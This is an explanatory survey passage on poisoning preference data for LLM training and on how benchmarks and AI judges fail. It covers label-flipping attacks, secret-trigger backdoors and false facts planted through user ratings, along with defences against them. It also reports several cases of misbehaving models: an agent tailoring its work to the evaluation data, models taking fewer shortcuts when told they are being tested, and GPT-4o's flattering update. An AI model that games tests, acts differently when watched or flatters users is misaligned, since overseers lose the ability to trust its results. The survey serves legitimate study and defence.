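Reinforcement learning can then magnify a small change in the scores. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, give the standard formula for the model that this training would ideally produce:

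new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/τ)

The constant τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With τ = 0.1, raising one answer's score by 0.1 relative to another multiplies its odds by about 2.7, and raising it by 0.3 multiplies them by about 20. Real training does not fully reach this optimum, so the effect is usually smaller.

### The same flip in DPO

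DPO uses the same loss with its own score, r = β log(p/p₀), where β is a constant and p and p₀ are the answer's probabilities under the model in training and its frozen starting copy. The two models are identical at the start, so every r is zero and every label has the same weight in the gradient, 0.5β. A flipped label therefore lowers the good answer's probability relative to the bad one's by as much as a correct label would raise it. DPO trains the language model directly on the labels, so there is no separate reward model that the developer could inspect first.

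Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out the effect of a flip for a simplified kind of model, called log-linear. It describes each answer by a fixed list of numbers, its features, and learns one weight per feature. Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Flipping one pair changes that pair's gradient by

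βv

where v is the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. This shift stays the same throughout training, whatever the model has learned, so anyone with the data can calculate it in advance. Labels on two very different answers matter most, while a flip between two nearly identical answers does almost nothing. In a full language model the shift changes as training proceeds, so a calculation made at the start becomes less accurate.

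### Three aims and the access they need

| Aim | Example | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Making the model worse overall | Less helpful or less safe answers | Labels |
| Favouring a topic, product or trait | Praise for one company, or longer answers | Labels, if existing answers already differ in this respect; otherwise answers too |
| Planting behaviour that appears only after a trigger | Unsafe answers when the prompt contains a secret word | Usually prompts and labels, and sometimes answers |

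A hired rater normally controls only the labels, which Kusaka and colleagues consider the most realistic case. Someone who contributes to a public dataset may also be able to write prompts and answers. A chatbot user controls the prompt and the rating but not the wording of the answer.

An attacker who can change only the preference labels can still plant a trigger if the chosen word already occurs in the prompts. Triggered behaviour, often called a backdoor, is the hardest of the three to notice because the model passes any test that doesn't include the trigger.

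### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

The first experiments tested whether these attacks would work. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr planted a secret word that made a model comply with harmful requests. They had to poison about 5% of the preference data for the trigger to still work after both reward model training and reinforcement learning. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner and colleagues added new preference pairs rather than changing existing ones. Adding pairs equal to 1% to 5% of the original dataset was enough to make a model mention a chosen person or company favourably or unfavourably.

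*RLHFPoison*, by Wang and colleagues, simulated a rater who could only flip labels. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, report that the model wrote noticeably longer answers and otherwise behaved much as before. Wang and colleagues could also confine the long answers to prompts that began with a trigger word. Length is a convenient stand-in for a more harmful trait that someone might want to plant, because it is easy to measure.

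*PoisonBench* (Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared many models on two attacks. One inserted chosen content, and the other damaged a quality such as helpfulness when a trigger appeared. According to Abbas and colleagues, small increases in the poisoned share of the data could change the outputs disproportionately. Models also responded to variations of the trigger not seen in training, so a developer can't rely on searching for one fixed word.

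### How few flips are enough

Researchers later studied how few labels an attacker would need to flip. For a reward model with fixed features, the labels affect the result only through a sum over all pairs, in which each label multiplies that pair's difference in features. Two sets of labels with the same sum therefore train the same reward model. A large dataset has many such sets, so an attacker who has one that works can look for another with fewer flips. Kusaka and colleagues expressed this search as a standard optimisation problem and proved upper and lower bounds on the number of flips.

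They then repeated the *RLHFPoison* attack with 5% of the labels flipped, trained three models with DPO, and tried again with the reduced set of flips:

| Dataset | Model | Increase in answer length, 5% flipped | Reduction in flips | Increase in answer length with fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 13% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 29% | 11% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 25% | 8% | 37% |
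| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 30% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 108% | 30% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 163% | 20% | 127% |

On HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 pairs, a 30% reduction means about 5,600 flips instead of 8,000. But the attack also became weaker on that dataset, and the Llama figures there have wide margins of error. On a third dataset, with only 3,820 pairs, the method did not reduce the number of flips because the models had more features than there were training pairs. In simulated data, the method started to reduce flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features.

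One person would need about 470 hours to produce even 5,600 labels at five minutes per comparison, although a dishonest rater who doesn't read the answers could work much faster. A group of colluding raters or a worker with many accounts is a more plausible threat.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studies a more ambitious goal, which is to make training end at a particular model that the attacker has chosen. Let G be the length of the clean data's gradient at that target model. The flips have to cancel this gradient, and each can shift it by at most 2β, so

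number of flips ≥ G/(2β)

If G is 100 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 500 flips. The actual number is usually higher because the available flips rarely all point in the direction the attacker needs.

The paper also gives a test that can rule out an attack. If G is greater than √K × S, where S measures how strongly the flips can combine in a single direction, no set of K flips can cancel the gradient exactly. For example, if G is 100 and S is 10, fewer than 100 flips are not enough. A developer can run this test for a specific outcome they fear, but not for every outcome an attacker might want.

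The tests on real preferences were very small. Yang and colleagues flipped 7 of 50 preference pairs in one test and 10 of 401 in another, then checked whether their methods could find the flips. In the 50-pair test, both methods found all seven in less than a second. The researchers had created the target by making those flips, so a solution was certain to exist. The result shows that choosing flips can be fast, but it doesn't show that a handful of flips could redirect a commercial model.

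### Why some results call for far more poisoned data

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, reached a seemingly opposite result. Their attacker adds new pairs to a clean dataset and wants the trained model to match a target on all prompts, within a small margin. For single-turn RLHF with a linear reward model, they proved that the attacker can succeed with no more than

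(λW² + 2NW)/0.28

added pairs, rounded up. N is the number of clean pairs, W is the length of the list of weights that the attacker wants the reward model to learn, and λ is a penalty on large weights. With 100,000 clean pairs, W = 1 and a negligible λ, this is about 720,000 added pairs, seven times the original dataset.

The formula from Nika and colleagues is an upper bound on the number of added pairs an attacker needs. That number is certain to be enough, but a clever attacker might manage with far fewer. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite it as showing that an attacker needs a number of pairs proportional to the size of the dataset. Nika and colleagues also proved a lower bound for DPO, but it subtracts N, so with a large clean dataset it falls below zero and sets no minimum. An attacker may still need to inject a lot of data, but the proof doesn't establish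 this.

The goals also differ, because making answers longer changes one trait, whereas matching a target model means controlling its answers to everything. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, a second paper by the same team (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), shows how much harder the second goal is. The target model had moved as far from its starting point as honest training would take it, but in the opposite direction. In datasets of 6,000 pairs, flipping 5% of the labels left about 70% of the opposing gradient in place, and flipping 30% left 10% to 17%. In the experiments by Kusaka and colleagues, the same 5% was more than enough to make answers longer.

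Flipping an existing label also has a larger effect than adding a corrupted pair, as it did in the leaderboard audits, because adding a pair leaves all the honest labels in place to counteract it.

### False knowledge from thumbs up and thumbs down

Ordinary users can also influence training if the developer trains on their ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulates a single user who can write prompts and click thumbs up or thumbs down but can't edit the answers or the training data. The user writes prompts that sometimes lead the model to produce a false statement, then gives the false version a thumbs up and the true one a thumbs down. The next round of training makes the model more likely to give the false version to all users.

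The researchers first measured how much false knowledge this kind of training could instil under ideal conditions, by putting false answers directly into the data. They trained open models with about 7 billion parameters on 2,000 examples, 10% of which were poisoned. The falsehoods included facts about an invented animal called a wag. After training, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions. Its score on a short general-knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so routine testing would probably have missed the change.

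Those two percentages come from an attacker with direct access to the data, which a real user doesn't have. Hillel and colleagues report using ratings alone, over hundreds of interactions, to plant invented facts, false financial news and a tendency to write insecure code. The attack succeeded with DPO and with KTO, a training method that suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it learns from individual approvals and disapprovals.

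It is much less clear that one user could do this to a large commercial chatbot. In the main experiment the attacker supplied 200 of 2,000 examples, or 10%, but 200 ratings among 10 million would be 0.002%. Hillel and colleagues cite research by Souly and colleagues which found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If that also holds for user ratings, a large dataset offers little protection. The experiment can't settle this because it didn't vary the size of the dataset. A developer might also filter out such ratings, since prompts that steer the model towards a prepared statement look unusual.

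### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

User feedback can damage a model even without an attacker. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began rolling back the update on 28 April.

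The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that this and other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI describes the thumbs data as one of several changes that may have contributed, so it's unclear from this episode how much harm the ratings would have done alone.

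The training target had come to include people's liking for flattery, which also distorts rankings. People who enjoyed being praised could sincerely click thumbs up, so a search for bots or malicious accounts would have found nothing wrong.

DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off" before release, but that OpenAI went ahead because users responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. Those tests were a poor safeguard because they measured much the same short-term approval as the thumbs ratings. OpenAI had not explicitly told its testers to look for flattery. It has since said that it will give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

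The deliberate attacks in this section, by contrast, are all experiments in which researchers poisoned their own data. None of the studies reports an outsider corrupting the preference data of a deployed model. The spam reported in Scale's work for Google was not meant to corrupt a model. As with vote fraud, the lack of known cases proves little, since developers usually keep preference data private.

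### More labels and limits on each rater

Majority voting can correct the labels of scattered malicious raters as well as careless ones. If 10% of raters reverse every label and the rest always agree, assigning three random raters to each pair reduces the share of wrong labels from 10% to 2.8%. This requires three times as many labels, or a third as many pairs on the same budget.

Collecting several labels per pair gives much weaker protection if attackers can choose which labels to flip. In simulations by Kusaka and colleagues, the number of labels per pair hardly affected the share of labels that an attacker had to flip. They trained on each label separately instead of taking a majority vote. With three labels per pair, an attacker would still need three times as many flips in total as with one, which helps the defender if the attacker controls a fixed number of accounts.

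A cap on each rater's labels forces an attacker to obtain more accounts. In a dataset of 100,000 labels, a cap of 100 limits one rater to 0.1% of the data, so flipping 5% of the labels would take 50 accounts. For chatbot feedback, if each user could submit only ten ratings, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit the 200 poisoned examples in *LLM Hypnosis*. These account totals are calculations, since the attack studies count flipped labels and not the people behind them. A cap needn't reduce the model's ordinary performance if the developer recruits enough raters from the start, but an attacker can get around it by buying more accounts, as with vote limits on a leaderboard.

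### Filtering suspicious pairs

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, examined the reward model's internal activity to find preference pairs that matter for safety. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. They selected 32 safety-related features from the 16,384, such as one that responds to content promoting harm. They then scored each pair by how much safer its chosen answer looked than its rejected one.

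Discarding the lowest-scoring pairs improved the reward model on a safety test, and the paper reports no loss in general chat performance. An attacker could use the same scores to choose which pairs to flip. When the researchers flipped a small number of the highest-scoring pairs, the safety score dropped substantially while the chat score barely changed. A developer who checks only general chat performance could therefore fail to notice that someone has made the reward model less safe.

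Shi and colleagues tested the filter and the attack separately, so they didn't show that the filter can undo planted flips. The developer also has to know which quality the filter should protect. A filter built around safety features, for example, is unlikely to flag pairs that favour a brand of shoes.

### Training that tolerates a fixed number of flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) describes methods that don't try to identify false labels. The developer assumes that an attacker has flipped at most K labels, then removes the K pairs whose flips would shift the gradient most. These are the pairs with the longest vector βv. Flipping a label reverses v but doesn't change its length, so the developer can find these pairs without knowing which labels are false. A softer version keeps the pairs but gives them less weight. Either version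 can include a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 training pairs from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. The table shows how far each model's preferences among 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on clean data. Zero means no difference.

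| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips of the highest-impact pairs | Flips towards a chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Removing K pairs | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Removing K pairs, with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random noise | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, built for shifts in the data | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

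No method is best in every column. Removing pairs works very well when the attacker flips exactly those pairs, but it slightly worsens the result under the targeted attack, where only 42% of the flips were among the removed pairs. The penalty helps against the targeted attack but moves the model away from the clean result even without an attack.

The correction for random noise by Chowdhury and colleagues can do harm when the errors are not random. It takes an estimated flip rate ε and adjusts the loss so that random flips cancel out on average. This multiplies the effect of each label by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 2.5 when ε is 0.3. When an attacker chose the flips to point the same way, the correction amplified them, and the model ended up almost four times as far from the clean result as with ordinary DPO.

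The zeros in the "no attack" column are correct only if the developer knows there are no flips. A developer who expects 48,000 flips when there are none will discard 30% of a clean dataset. Doing so gave a distance of 0.018, or 0.007 with the softer version. Both are less than the effect of 30% random flips on ordinary DPO.

Smaller attacks may not justify a defence at all. The team repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from the same Reddit data, this time comparing preferences between two answers, so these distances are not comparable with the earlier ones:

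| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Penalty only | Removing pairs, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 20% | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.039 |

With 5% of the labels flipped, the defended models ended up twice as far from the clean result as the undefended one. At 20% and 30%, the defence helped a lot, but most of the benefit came from the penalty, which needs no estimate of K. The choice of K also mattered little with the penalty in place. At 20%, the combined method beat ordinary DPO whether the developer assumed 1% or 32%.

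All the distances measure how close a model is to one trained on clean data, not how good its answers are, so the harm to users is unknown. The main experiments used log-linear models with 384 features. Until someone repeats them on full language models, a developer who suspects a small attack has better reason to screen raters and keep an earlier version of the model ready than to switch to one of these losses.

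## What benchmarks and AI judges do better and worse than people

Paid raters can cheat, strangers can rig a public vote, and false labels can damage any model trained on them. Scoring answers with an automatic benchmark or an AI judge can avoid many of these problems and save a lot of money. But benchmarks cover only work that a program can check, and AI judges have their own biases.

In the table below, the costs for AI judges come from Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compared ways of prompting them. The repeatability results come from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges. The example of manipulating a judge comes from *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

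| | Human raters | Automatic benchmarks | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per judgement | $0.74 (crowdworker) to $86 (professional reviewing a long task) | Almost nothing beyond running the model | $0.001 to $0.015 for short answers |
| Time per judgement | 5 minutes to nearly 2 hours | Usually seconds | Usually seconds |
| Repeatability | Two annotators repeated 76% and 84% of their labels | Same answer, same score | Average test–retest reliability of 0.94 |
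| Coverage of real use | Anything users ask, if the rater understands it | Only tasks with checkable results | Any text, but often without knowing what the user wanted |
| Example of manipulation | 696 false votes took a model from 2nd to 1st in a simulation | Training on the test items | Rewording abstracts raised AI review scores for 38% of papers, at about $1 each |

AI judges are much faster than people. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 AI judgements in five weeks, which would have taken people about 45,000 hours at five minutes each.

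### Test items that leak into training

A model that has seen a benchmark's questions and answers in training can score well by remembering them. Researchers call this contamination. It is hard to avoid with a public benchmark because developers train models on large amounts of public text and code.

SWE-bench Verified, once the standard coding benchmark, asks models to fix bugs that people have already fixed in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen.

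Many of the tests were faulty too. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions. That is at least 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would score no more than about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months and was close to that limit. Since a model could pass a faulty test if it had memorized the details the test required, a score above 84% might partly reflect memorization.

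Public votes are less exposed to contamination, because visitors keep bringing new prompts.

### Benchmarks that stop separating models

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all get nearly the same score, usually close to the maximum. It gives little help in choosing between them, as *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) points out. For example, if one model answers 188 of 200 questions correctly and another answers 192, their scores differ by two percentage points. Assuming the two results are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so it could easily be luck.

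In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* described many reasoning benchmarks in science, maths and coding as clearly saturated, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Harder replacement benchmarks don't last long. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer coding tasks, to replace SWE-bench Verified. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, at least 10 points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some of these have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes.

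The audit also shows how much a "checkable" benchmark depends on people. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 broken, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, found 200.

Epoch AI recommends that new benchmarks drop at least one feature of the old ones: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, or tasks that human experts do better than models. A benchmark without easy grading will need human raters or AI judges again.

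### Tuning to the test

Even if no test items have leaked, a developer can choose the training data, settings or model version that scores best on a particular benchmark. The score then overstates how well the model will do elsewhere. Meta did something similar for a human vote with its special version of Llama 4 Maverick.

A model working as an agent can also tune its own work to a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, the author gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 to speed up some software. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the function that the test measured, and tailored some of its optimisations to the evaluation data. Both can raise the score without making the software as fast for other users. The author had picked a task with known flaws and raised the target score, so this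 example doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary runs.

### Models that recognise a test

A test result is also misleading if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures how well a model can tell records of 413 test sessions from records of 333 real ones. It does not measure whether recognising a test changes what the model does, which is mainly what an evaluator needs to know.

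Telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it is being tested apparently can change how it behaves. peralice ran the model on a task designed to encourage cheating, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the line added, the share of runs in which the model took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it only fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, since the work took a couple of days and covered one change to one task.

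In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models for OpenAI and found that all of them did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line also included what the benchmark measured.

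Recognizing a test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Those episodes may have differed in other ways, so the suspicion may not have caused the lower rate.

To correct a score for a model's awareness that it is being tested, an evaluator needs to know the direction and size of the change in its behaviour, which developers don't always report. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

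### How an AI judge works

The evaluator gives the judge a question, two answers and some instructions, and asks for a verdict of A, B or tie, usually with reasons. Soumik tried several additions to this basic prompt:

- **Rubric.** The judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before giving a verdict.
- **Step-by-step reasoning.** The judge has to analyse the answers before choosing.
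- **Order swap.** The evaluator runs the judge twice with the answers in opposite positions, and records a tie if the two verdicts disagree.

The best result came from using all three, which takes two calls per comparison. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash then matched the human label 71.0% of the time, 7.5 points more often than with the basic prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 matched it 69.5% of the time. The difference between the models is within the margin of error, about 5 points on each figure, but Gemini cost about $0.001 per comparison and Claude about $0.015. At those prices, the 4,900 comparisons would cost about $5 with Gemini or $74 with Claude, compared with at least $3,600 with crowdworkers.

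Norman and colleagues report higher agreement on the same benchmark, between 79% and 85%, partly because they left out pairs that people had called ties. Their kappas are much lower, from 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with their chance rate of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. A more likely explanation is that the kappas include the ties, which judges often get wrong. Two published agreement rates can't be compared fairly without knowing how each one treats ties.

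### Agreement with people

*GDPval* reports that its automatic grader agreed with people 66% of the time, while people agreed with one another 71% of the time. Judged against that 71%, the grader may be doing well. Three studies from 2026 also compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another: *MKA*, which tests agents on professional tasks; *The Alien Space of Science*, in which experts compared AI-written research reports; and *InsightPro*, in which experts scored research ideas.

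| Study | What they judged | AI judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Factual checks on professional work | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Finished professional work | 66% | 71% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Research reports | 68% | 58% |
| *InsightPro* | Research ideas | 0.59 (correlation) | 0.57 (correlation) |

*MKA* has the highest agreement between judge and person in the table, but not the highest relative to how often two people agree. The judge disagreed with a person on 3.8% of checks, while two people disagreed on 0.2%, so the judge was 19 times as likely to disagree.

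In the comparison of research reports, GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts more often than the experts agreed with one another. A judge can do this without any special insight if it always chooses the report that most experts prefer. If experts split 70 to 30 on every pair, that judge would match 70% of their votes, but two experts would agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Such a judge is a good guide to what most experts prefer, but it doesn't necessarily notice faults that they miss. The experiment also had only ten pairs of reports, and the 95% interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54% to 80%.

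*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes an unfair comparison that often makes AI judges look better than they are. Evaluators compare the judge's ratings with the median of several people's ratings, but compare each person's ratings with another individual's. A median is less noisy than one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with.

Their fix is to compare each person's ratings with the median of the others' ratings. For example, six people rated how well notes on software changes explained the reasons for them. On the notes they disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa), while people's agreement with one another was 0.40. But a person's agreement with the median of the others was 0.57, so most of GPT-4's apparent lead disappeared, and what remained was not statistically significant.

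He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on nine sets of ratings of software text and code. On every set, all three models agreed with the median rating significantly less than a held-out person did. The researchers reused prompts written for older models, so better prompts or newer models might agree more. In *InsightPro*, agreement with experts rose with the strength of the judge, from 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra.

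### Order, length and a judge's own style

Some AI judges favour an answer because of its position. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so a judge without this bias would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, but Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away, choosing one position about 69% of the time. Qwen was also the most repeatable judge they tested, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992. Repeatability is weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge can give the same biased verdict every time.

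Soumik found almost no order bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was 12.5 points off in Norman and colleagues' study. The results probably differ because Soumik used pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie, while Norman and colleagues used real pairs in which the judge had to weigh one answer against another.

The evidence on length conflicts in a similar way. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of at most 0.01 between extra length and winning for every judge, which is surprisingly low because longer answers are often more complete. Soumik padded answers to about 2.8 times their length without improving them. The share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the shorter version. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026)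 also found a preference for padded answers among judges that handle images as well as text. Evaluators who expect padding should test their judge on padded answers.

Formatting had a larger effect. When Soumik gave five AI judges the same content in plain prose and with headings, lists and bold text, four strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Two annotators can't represent readers in general, but the gap suggests that these judges exaggerate a weak human preference.

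Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that judges also tend to favour their own answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites later work that links this to how familiar the text is to the judge. If familiarity is the cause, a judge may also favour another company's model that writes in a similar style, so choosing a judge from outside the models under test helps but may not remove the bias. The same paper cites evidence that a panel of small judges from different model families can match human raters better than one large judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists other known biases, including a preference for certain emotional tones, which human voters also have.

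### Raising a score by rewording

Li and colleagues tested whether authors could get better AI reviews of a scientific paper by rewriting only its abstract, about 3.5% of the text. In each of five rounds, a language model wrote four new versions of the abstract, an AI reviewer scored the paper six times with each, and the best version became the starting point for the next round. The researchers then collected eight new reviews of the paper with the original abstract and eight with the rewritten one.

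Researchers tried three kinds of rewording to raise the scores AI reviewers gave papers: keeping the exact meaning, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating its claims. Using the best of the three, they significantly raised the score of about 38% of 80 rejected conference papers. On a 10-point scale, the average gain for those papers was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. The attack took about five minutes and $1 per paper.

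Luck can't explain most of this. Even if every paper had three independent chances to pass a 5% significance test by accident, only about 14% would pass. Exaggeration is a less convincing example of gaming than the other two methods, because it might also impress human reviewers. But the method that worked best was writing a new abstract from a summary, and the researchers intended that abstract to stay faithful to the paper.

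Keeping secret which model reviews a paper offers limited protection, since abstracts written to please one model often raised scores from others. An author may not need repeated attempts, as *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a single AI rewrite of a paper raised its scores without breaking any current conference policy.

These experiments are about papers, not chatbot answers, but model developers can do something similar by training a model to write in the way a known judge rewards. This can raise the model's score on every question without making its answers more useful.

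### What the user knows and the judge doesn't

Some answers look fine to everyone except the person who asked. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether an AI judge could recognise a correction that a user had prompted.

They started with answers to 500 hard prompts and had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in them, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. The same model and the smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised every flawed answer twice, once with simulated user feedback that explained the fix and once without feedback. They also ran the experiment on 1,000 examples from real conversations in which users had complained or asked for changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions, given the user's original request but not the feedback.

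| Flawed answers | Model that revised them | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without feedback | Judge chose correctly when only the revision with feedback fixed the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 80.8% | 49.2% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 70% | 34% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 53% | 26% | 54% |

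Feedback led to more fixes in every row, but the judge usually preferred the revisions made without it. For planted errors revised by Gemini 3 Flash, the judge chose the revision without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one with feedback 27.2%, and called the rest ties. An evaluator relying on this judge would have concluded that user feedback made the answers worse.

Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because a judge can see that an answer confuses cause and effect without asking the user anything. The judge chose the original answer over its corrupted copy at least 96% of the time, but did much worse when the two revisions also differed in wording and layout. The researchers found that revisions made without feedback had more changes of style and fewer of substance, and concluded that style had swayed the judge.

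The real conversations are closer to the problem of information that only the user has, such as an error message that appeared when they ran the code. But they are weaker evidence, because another AI check decided whether each revision had fixed the flaw, and it agreed with a human annotator much less on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24) than on planted errors (0.81). The 34% in the table may therefore be quite inaccurate.

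The experiment also left out the most personal feedback. If someone asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan, the researchers excluded the example because the correction wouldn't apply to other users. No judge could guess that preference from the prompt, so the study may understate how much users know that a judge doesn't.

Replacing the AI with a hired rater wouldn't solve this, because the rater sees the same prompt and lacks the user's knowledge. The researchers tried having people compare the revisions, but the task was too hard because the answers were long and covered many specialised subjects. The result is a reason to ask the person who wrote the prompt. Even a complaint without details helps. In a smaller test, telling Gemini 3 Flash only that its answer was wrong raised the share of planted errors it fixed from 86.3% to 89.7%.

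### Should human votes be the standard?

One argument for human votes is that automatic methods already depend on them. Besides AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, Zhao and colleagues list WildBench and MixEval among the benchmarks whose developers validated them against Chatbot Arena. For many questions, people's reactions are also what the evaluator wants to measure. An explanation that confuses most of its intended readers has failed, whatever score an AI judge gives it. Real users also ask more varied questions than a fixed test contains.

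Critics reply that a popular answer can be wrong, since an untrained rater can't tell whether a tax calculation or a drug dose is correct. Checkable tasks are also harder for outsiders to manipulate, because a thousand fake accounts can't make a broken program pass its tests. A developer can still cheat by training on the tests, but the evaluator can make this much harder by keeping them private.

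Critics are right that AI judges are unreliable on correctness, though the judges do reflect people's taste, as their defenders claim. Evaluators go wrong when they use votes that reflect taste as evidence that a judge can assess quality in general.

Suppose that style accounts for a fifth of the variance in Arena scores, quality accounts for the rest, and the two are uncorrelated. A judge that measured quality perfectly would have a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89, with Arena's scores. A judge that also rewarded style as much as voters do would have a correlation of 1, so a developer who chose between them by their correlation with Arena would pick the biased one. Citing that correlation as independent support for Arena's ranking would then be circular, because the developer chose the judge for agreeing with Arena.

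Arena itself doesn't treat AI judges and human votes as interchangeable, which was its objection to the Arena-Hard result from Singh and colleagues.

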